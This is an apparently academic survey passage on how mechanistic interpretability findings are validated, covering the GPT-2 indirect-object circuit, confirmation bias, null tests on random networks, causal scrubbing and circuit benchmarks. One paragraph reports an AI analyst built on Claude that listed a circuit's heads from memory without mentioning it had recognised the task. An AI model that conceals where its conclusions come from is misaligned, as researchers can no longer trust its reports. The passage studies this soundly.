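Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave a higher score to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The logit difference, which is the gap between the two names' scores before the model converts them into probabilities, averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

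A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Three types of head match the three steps:

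| Type of head | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | last word | second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | last word | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven types. Some of these heads detect the repetition by a second route, and two "negative" name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

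The evidence for copying is particularly good because it comes from the heads' weights. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The second step differs slightly from the algorithm's description. The heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, so the model mainly steers the name movers away from a position in the text. Patching in a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8%.

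### How the circuit did on its tests

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, one of which measured its faithfulness. They replaced the activity of all heads outside the circuit with averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46.

The backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. A complete circuit should include these heads, so the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. The circuit and the full model responded similarly when they removed randomly chosen heads or all heads of one type. But when they searched for the set of heads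 whose removal would produce the largest mismatch, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly in this search.

The last test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Every head passed, although some contributed only about 1% of the logit difference.

These results depend on which sentences the researchers averaged over. Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and the heads that detect the repeat might have seemed unimportant. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names. They also left the MLPs in place, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads choose between two names, but not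 what the MLPs contribute.

Averages over many sentences can also hide failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the sentences on which the circuit did worst and found that its output could differ greatly from the full model's, even on the original task. Some failures involved romantic contexts, while others had no obvious pattern.

### Wason's number task

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and after each set Wason told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

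The rule was "increasing numbers", and only six students got it right at their first announcement. Most of the others proposed something narrower, such as "increasing by two". They had typically tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which follow both rules and so can't distinguish between them. Of the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong, 15 had never tried a set that conflicted with a reason they had written down. The 22 also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8 for those who got it right.

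It would be easy to conclude that people should always try to prove themselves wrong by testing cases that don't fit their guess. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that testing cases expected to fit is often sound. Whether it works depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two":

| True rule | 8, 10, 12 | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
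|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing by two | yes | yes | no |
| Increasing | yes | yes | yes |
| Even numbers increasing by two | yes | no | no |

Wason's task was hard because the students' guesses were almost always narrower than the true rule, and only a case that such a guess excludes, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that it is wrong. When a guess is broader than the true rule, only a case that fits the guess, such as 3, 5, 7, can expose the error.

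Testing expected cases is also efficient when the property is rare. A researcher might think a head detects repeated names. Most random sentences contain no repeated names, so the head will do nothing, as expected. Sentences with repeated names are much more likely to reveal a mistake. But they can't show that the head also responds to repeated verbs or numbers, so the researcher needs to test sentences without repeated names too.

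### What a good fit leaves open

Roberts and Pashler (2000) made a related argument about psychological theories in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* A theory that matches the data gains little support if it would also have matched most other plausible results. To judge a fit, readers need to know what the theory rules out, how precisely the data are known, and whether the results could realistically have contradicted it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, support depends on how probable the result is if the theory is false as well as how probable it is if the theory is true.

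By this standard, the 87% is hard to interpret on its own, since a smaller circuit scored higher. GPT-2's correct answers also don't support the three-step algorithm over others that would give the same answers, such as outputting whichever name isn't the subject of the last clause.

Wang and colleagues ran a test that helps distinguish these two. They added a sentence so that both names were repeated. In the opening example, they could add "Mary had a good day" just before "John gave a drink to". The three-step algorithm then removes both names and leaves no answer, while the rule about the last clause still gives "Mary".

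| Sentences | Share in which the model preferred the wrong name |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% |
| "John" mentioned once more | 0.4% |
| "Mary" mentioned once more | 23.4% |

The jump to 23.4% is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, and the second row shows that the extra sentence alone didn't cause it. But the model still preferred "Mary" about 77% of the time, which the three steps can't explain, so it must also use something that distinguishes the two repeated names. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences.

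### Expectations in network research

Researchers can repeat the students' mistake by testing only the algorithm they first thought of. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it has an algorithm that people can understand, and they present that algorithm before the circuit, though this order may simply be the clearest way to write the paper. An interchange intervention always requires the researcher to choose an algorithm first, and a high score isn't evidence about the ones nobody tried. With unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm that solves the task would get a high score.

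Choosing which examples to publish has a similar effect. Lindsey and colleagues reported getting satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. Without that figure, a reader who saw only the successes would overestimate how often the method works.

Analysts can also see only what fits their hypothesis when they label a unit by the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined one neuron in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to dated events. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each dataset on its own suggested a clear label, but the three labels were unrelated.

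To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were a top ten or a random selection:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Top activations along a random direction | 82% |
| Random selection | 14% |

A random direction looked as meaningful as a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences have a different theme in each dataset. A pattern in the ten sentences furthest along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything. The researchers also found some directions along which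 particular words became steadily more or less common, which is better evidence because it uses the whole range of activations.

Researchers can also keep using a label after the evidence stops supporting it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head in another model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

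They made this discovery while testing an AI analyst built on Claude Opus 4.1, which ran its own experiments on heads from six published circuits. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. To test whether it used the experiments, they mixed shuffled results into the real ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply once shuffled results exceeded 70% of the mixture. It therefore wasn't relying on memory alone, but an analyst that already knows the published answer still can't independently confirm it.

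### One task, 15,840 analyses

Two analysts with no stake in the answer may still disagree because they made different reasonable choices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that research groups in brain imaging reached different results from the same dataset and the same question. Psychologists have responded to this flexibility in analysis with preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results, so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the answer they wanted.

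In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied both ideas to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The preregistered plan listed 18,480 combinations of settings for finding a circuit automatically, all taken from published software. The settings included how to score connections, what to substitute for removed activity, how to measure a circuit's performance and which sentences to use. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Fewer than half of these, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the performance threshold.

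A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, classifying the circuit as small, moderate or large and as mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, described a large circuit in early layers, and the next, from 28%, described a small one in late layers. Using the same performance measure throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

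Much of the disagreement came from circuit size:

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits that differ | Random circuits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |

When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the discovered ones were more consistent than those made of random connections. This held at every size from 10 to 200 connections, so the methods find something real about the model. Over all pairs, the discovered circuits seem less consistent, but that comparison is misleading because circuits of 1,000 or more random connections touch every head and MLP in the model and always produce the same statement. Preregistration alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake, since the misleading comparison was part of the plan. Mahale avoided it by also breaking the results down by size.

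"Early layers" and "late layers" may contradict each other less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' circuit has duplicate token heads in early layers and name movers in layers 9 and 10. Keeping only the strongest connections might reveal the name movers, while keeping more of them might reveal mostly earlier components. Both analyses would describe parts of the same three steps. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the descriptions differ, and the number of different algorithms behind them could be much smaller. Mahale, the sole author, also studied only one model and one task. A planned replication on Pythia-160M had not been run when the results came out in August 2026.

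Even when the method stays the same, a different sample of sentences can change the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the data for three tasks in three models. On average, two circuits from the same model and task shared 56% of their combined connections. The circuits differ partly because a connection's importance varies from one sentence to another, even when researchers measure it exactly.

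### Many circuits, one mechanism

Circuits with different connections could still carry out the same computation, just as the XOR networks contained many circuits that gave perfect answers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the correct output was D. The inputs used words from one of four frequency ranges, from rarer to very common, or a mixture. For each model and each of these five types of input, the researchers extracted three circuits, 75 in total.

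The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy rare words in a special way. Many of the differences came from the extraction process, since even circuits extracted from different samples of the same frequency range differed. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common words also worked.

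A failure to find a difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Removing components confirmed that these networks used different parts for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

Mahale anticipated the objection that the GPT-2 circuits might be interchangeable too, and checked whether pairs of them got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given each circuit's accuracy. This is evidence that the circuits don't behave interchangeably, but weaker evidence that their mechanisms differ. Many of the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they barely did the task. And two accurate circuits might follow the same steps but err on different sentences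 because they leave out different supporting connections. Moving activations between the circuits, as Makou and colleagues did, would test more directly whether they share a mechanism.

Both results can be right, because Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the extraction method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Together, the results suggest that a difference in connections is poor evidence for a difference in algorithm, and that researchers have to test whether the computation differs.

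The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of circuit. When scoring a circuit, some researchers keep only the connections the selection method chose, while others keep every outgoing connection from a selected component. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Null tests on random networks

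In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, even 20 independent tests on pure noise have a 64% chance of producing at least one positive result.

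*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes an equivalent check for networks. A researcher gives a network random weights, so that it has learned nothing, and runs the whole analysis on it. Researchers have found apparently meaningful features, circuits and alignments in such networks. A single comparison can show that a method is unreliable, as it did for the flexible alignment maps tested on Pythia. To test a particular finding, the researcher repeats the analysis on B random networks and calculates

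p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 it is 1/21, just under the usual 0.05.

The test changed the conclusions of three probing experiments. In the first, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to read from BERT's activations whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. When probes were used to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

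Probes do well on random networks because these networks preserve information about their input. "Excellent" and "terrible" still produce different activations in a random network, and a probe can learn which activations go with positive reviews. Chance accuracy is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network has computed.

The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training added some geographical structure. But much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing would not have shown.

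Researchers can use this version of the test to measure what the layers add to the embeddings, or randomise everything to check whether training matters at all. They can also compare a trained network with a partly trained one, or shuffle the labels. They should say which comparison they made, because a finding may hold under one comparison but not another.

In the toy system that stores 2x, the null test would reveal a problem that control tasks missed. A random version would store x multiplied by some other number, and a linear probe could still read x + 1 from it perfectly, so the probe result would have p = 1. Interventions would pass the test, because a system with random weights would almost never give the outputs that 2(x + 1) predicts. But they would also pass for 2x + 2, so outperforming every random network wouldn't show which of the two algorithms the system runs.

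## Standards for validating a claimed algorithm

A finding can come from a preregistered analysis, pass a null test and still be consistent with several algorithms. Researchers have therefore proposed further standards for what a paper should argue and disclose, and for how to run the experiments. Some require little more than a page of text, while others need more computing power than is practical.

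### From a measurement to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose six principles for getting from a measurement to a mechanism. Here is roughly what they would require of research on the circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Principle | What researchers would have to do | Done so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Check that other probes and patching methods give the same result | Partly |
| Explanatory object | Compare explanations in terms of circles and of single neurons | Yes |
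| Use | Move the named month on the circle and see if the answer changes | Yes |
| Role | Find a patch for which rotation and addition predict different outputs | Yes |
| Organisation | Work out how the model gets from 14 to February | No |
| Invariance | Repeat the work in other models | No |

The principle about measurement exists because results can depend on the method used. Activation patching, for example, can produce different results depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the output.

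Under the principle about the explanatory object, researchers should not assume that the mechanism exists at the level their method examined. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode features of the task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those features. Anyone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. Testing for invariance can then show which level is stable. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network may find different features that occupy much the same subspaces.

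Researchers can use these principles to catch the mistake of treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one. But the principles set no standard for how strong the evidence has to be or which rival hypotheses a researcher has to rule out. Answering all six questions takes many experiments, so Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may address only some of them.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, put more weight on rivals. They ask researchers to describe a mechanism at four levels, and use the recall of facts as an example:

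1. The task is to supply a missing attribute, such as "Paris" for France and "capital".
2. The algorithm might promote words associated with France and words associated with capitals, add up the results and pick the highest.
3. The basic operation might be a memory that recognises a key and returns a value.
4. The implementation might be the MLPs in the middle layers.

This hypothesis makes predictions that could turn out false. Some weights in an MLP's first matrix should respond strongly to "France", and the corresponding weights in its second matrix should promote words associated with France. Vilas and colleagues want tests of such predictions to be severe, meaning that a wrong hypothesis would very probably fail them. They recommend comparing the predictions with those for an untrained network and for any other plausible mechanism.

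One framework requires a hypothesis about every component, which is a lot of work. Its proponents argue that partial explanations mislead people. For example, researchers had located factual information in particular MLP layers of a GPT model, but they could not use this to determine where to intervene to edit a fact. The severity of a test, like a likelihood ratio, depends on which rival hypotheses the researcher considers.

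In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make the much easier request that researchers state which of Marr's levels each study's main claim is about. Doing so would have helped in the dispute over modular addition, where some of the rival accounts described the same network at different levels.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a practice from econometrics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another have to say what must be true for their data to reveal it. Lin and Liu would ask the same of interpretability papers:

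1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions fail.

For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Reviewers with this list could have asked about dormant routes before Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem.

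Lin and Liu also had two people classify 30 papers using only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues. Neither found a section on assumptions in any of the papers, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because that information wouldn't normally reveal a section in the main text. Their audit of ten papers included searches of the main text, though one person did all the classifying.

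Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They also concede that the sections could become boilerplate. Disclosure still takes little work compared with the other proposals, and it gives critics something specific to test. It can't expose an assumption that neither the researchers nor their critics have noticed.

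### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Most interventions test whether the output changes as predicted. A hypothesis about a network also implies that some changes should make no difference. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues turned this implication into a general test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a researcher who thinks that part of a network detects whether a number is even. While the network processes 4, the researcher replaces that part's activation with its value from 10. If the part conveys only evenness, the output should stay the same. If the network also uses that part to tell 4 from 10, the output may change, which would show that the hypothesis was incomplete.

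The full procedure intervenes on every connection in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that each connection receives values from random inputs, and that for connections inside the hypothesised circuit, these inputs must agree on the relevant variable.

Causal scrubbing is good at detecting when a hypothesis leaves out information, but poor at detecting unnecessary detail. In the toy system, the hypothesis that h stands for x + 1 allows swaps only between inputs with the same x + 1, which must also have the same x. These swaps change nothing, so the hypothesis passes. The hypothesis that h stands for 2x also passes, as would a memorised table. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three tests and full causal abstraction as the strictest.

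The test can also require a lot of computation. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), it is impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because it treats every path through the network separately. Two possible routes at each of 20 steps would create more than a million paths, each requiring part of a run.

### Networks with a known circuit

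Researchers commonly accept a circuit if removing it impairs the behaviour (necessity) and running it alone reproduces the behaviour (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely necessary, sufficient and small at once. In an ordinary network, nobody knows which circuit is correct, so researchers can't check whether a method for finding circuits has found it.

One solution is to build networks around known algorithms. Researchers can write a program in the language RASP and hard-code it into a transformer's weights. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. These are trained to respond to patches as a known algorithm would, rather than hard-coded.

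Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared methods on ordinary models and on one network of this kind. For ordinary models, they measured how well a circuit reproduces the model's logit difference:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything removed) / (full model − everything removed).

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Because the result depends on the circuit's size, they measured it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculated the overall distance from 1. For the network with a known circuit, they could instead measure how often a method ranked a real connection above a false one. These are some of the results for the indirect-object task:

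| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) | Real connection ranked higher (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimate the effects of patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Estimate them in several steps | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learn which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Choose at random | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The first four methods look equally good on GPT-2, but patching each connection separately did worse than chance on the network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. The second column shows that a good score on GPT-2 is weak evidence that a method finds the right connections, though it doesn't show that any of the GPT-2 circuits is wrong, because it comes from a different network.

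A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on large language models, but success doesn't guarantee that it will, because ordinary training may produce much messier circuits. Also, the "right answer" is only the algorithm the designers had in mind. If they had built a network to compute 2x + 2, they would count 2(x + 1) as wrong, even if the results of every intervention were consistent with both.

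### Searching for a carried 1

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry but 30 + 47 doesn't, so patching the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With distributed alignment search, such patches succeeded 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2 2B, no method did better than chance. Distributed alignment search also found the position of the correct answer in simple multiple-choice questions, with 91–100% accuracy in the best layers of three models.

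The poor results for addition may reflect how the models add rather than a flaw in the method. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may have no variable for the carry, which would fit the evidence that Llama adds on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The models may instead store the carry in a nonlinear form.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods did substantially better at locating variables in a later competition using the benchmark. The improvement could be real progress, but flexible maps have also reached an IIA of 100% on networks with random weights. The benchmark's hidden test set gives some protection because, for the indirect-object task, it contains names absent from the public data, and a map that memorised its training examples would do badly on them. A map that learned to do the calculation in place of the network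 could still score well, and running every submission on random networks would help expose such maps.

### Guarantees while the testing continues

Researchers often watch their results as they come in, test more where they find failures, and stop when the evidence seems good enough. An ordinary confidence interval assumes they fixed the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop.

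For scores between 0 and 1, a simple 95% interval for n tests extends this far on either side of the average:

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

With 5,000 tests, the margin is 0.019. To let researchers check the results continually, Asiaee replaces the 0.05 with 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), which adds up to 0.05 over all values of n. This increases the margin after 5,000 tests to 0.046. A more sophisticated version takes advantage of scores that vary little, and typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on suspected failures if they give less weight to the kinds of test they run more often.

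These methods guard against conclusions based on too few tests or on stopping when the results happen to look good, but they don't show that the explanation is right. On the indirect-object task, 102 tests were enough to guarantee that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on average, and 110 tests were enough to guarantee the same for a circuit of only three heads.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of intervention the researcher chose. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee replaced a layer of 512 units with a version that kept 256 of them. The two versions agreed 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%.

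### Do two networks work the same way?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. If a small network and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to the large one.

One method tests whether two networks work the same way. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can convert one into the other with little error. If the two networks work the same way, each should be closer to its own variants about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variants,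 the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its elements. They made 100 networks from each program. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research, which had found different circuits in the two families.

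The method can reveal when two networks give the same answers but work differently. To make the variants, however, researchers have to know which parts don't matter, so a mistake about the circuit carries over into the comparison. A linear comparison also would not distinguish a network that stores 2x from one that stores x + 1.

### Identifying an algorithm by what a network learns quickly

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), try to separate even 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1). Their idea is that a network should learn a new task faster if the task requires fewer changes to its algorithm:

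| New task | Changes to 2x + 2 | Changes to 2(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | one: 2 becomes 4 | two: 4(x + 0.5) |
| 4x + 4 | two: both numbers become 4 | one: 4(x + 1) |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster.

They trained 100 small networks on 2x + 2 and then retrained each on six such pairs, up to 20x + 2 and 20x + 20. They attributed an algorithm to a network if it was faster on the side that algorithm predicted in at least five of the six pairs. By this rule, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first, and 33 did neither consistently. If each pair were a coin toss, about 22% of networks (2 × 7/64) would be expected to qualify, so 67 out of 100 is far more than chance would produce.

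None of the other methods tried reliably separated the two groups of networks. Probes decoded both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every hidden layer, and comparing the networks' activations, weights or errors on new inputs didn't help much either.

Similar differences appeared in networks that classify images. Each network had to sort four shapes into two groups, which it could do by detecting each shape separately or each group as a whole. A network that detects the shapes separately should learn a new grouping faster. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, the method classified 24 as using separate detectors and 29 as using joint ones. For three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 36 and 20.

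The arithmetic results show that networks have stable preferences, but not that these preferences reveal an algorithm. Each of the six pairs compares a constant of 2 with a larger constant, so a network that could easily learn large constants for some other reason would look as if it added first on every pair.

Morrison and colleagues themselves demonstrate a deeper problem. Their method can give different answers for the same network, depending on the learning rule. They built a tiny network that multiplies its input by 2 and then adds 2. With ordinary training, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, so their method indicated that it doubled first. They then started from the same network but changed the learning rule to penalise differences between its weights, which makes weights of 4 and 4 easier to reach than 4 and 2. This time it learned 4x + 4 faster, so the method indicated that it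 added first.

They describe this as a dilemma. If a network's parts determine its algorithm, the method got the second case wrong. If learning speed determines it, the algorithm depends partly on the learning rule. That is hard to accept as a description of what a network does on a particular run, because the learning rule has no effect once the weights are fixed. Learning speed seems to be better evidence of what a network could easily become than of what it does now.

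That is still useful, and the method can reveal differences between networks that interventions on a fixed network would miss. But it requires retraining each network many times, which may be impractical for the largest language models, and it can't work on a system that no longer learns.

### One correct algorithm or a useful account

When several explanations pass every test, researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network contains a single explanation of its own behaviour. Training builds structure into the network, and that structure is why it gives the answers it does on new inputs. An explanation that produces the same outputs as the network is faithful in their sense only if its intermediate values also match the network's activations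 at each layer.

This view is most persuasive for inputs that nobody has tested. Two explanations, such as doubling and a memorised table, may agree on every test so far and disagree on the next input. A researcher who knows the actual steps can predict where the network will fail. Knowing the steps also matters for repairs, since an engineer who has misidentified the faulty step may fix the wrong thing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations need to be falsifiable to be useful for debugging.

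In the toy system, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition picks out one algorithm, because the stored number is 2x, not x + 1. But suppose another system stores 3x and outputs two-thirds of it plus 2. Its stored number matches neither algorithm. If researchers may multiply the stored number by a constant, 2x + 2 fits. If they may also add a constant, 2(x + 1) fits too. As in the earlier problem of alignment maps, which algorithms fit depends on which transformations researchers allow.

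Other researchers care mainly about whether an account predicts and controls behaviour, and Geiger and colleagues lean this way. Morrison and colleagues describe a more radical view, in which algorithms are useful fictions, like the old earth-centred astronomy that predicted the planets' positions.

The practical view is strongest when two algorithms predict the same result for every possible intervention. No experiment on the fixed network could then distinguish them, and choosing one wouldn't help anyone predict or control what the network does.

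This standard can be demanding too, because an explanation has to improve on the predictions people could make without it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript, though the tools may have described the activations correctly.

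For many uses, it doesn't matter which side is right. Developers who want to monitor or steer a model need an explanation that works for the inputs and interventions they expect. A proof of a network's accuracy is also valid even if the explanation it relies on isn't the only one.

The difference matters more when the network will change. Two explanations that are equivalent now may predict different effects of retraining. If Morrison and colleagues are right about learning speed, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are an example. The difference also matters to scientists who want to know whether a person and a network solve a problem in the same way, because an account may predict the answers of both without describing the steps either one takes. Even a correct explanation of the network would give these scientists only a hypothesis about the person, and Hu and colleagues point out that this hypothesis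 needs independent evidence.
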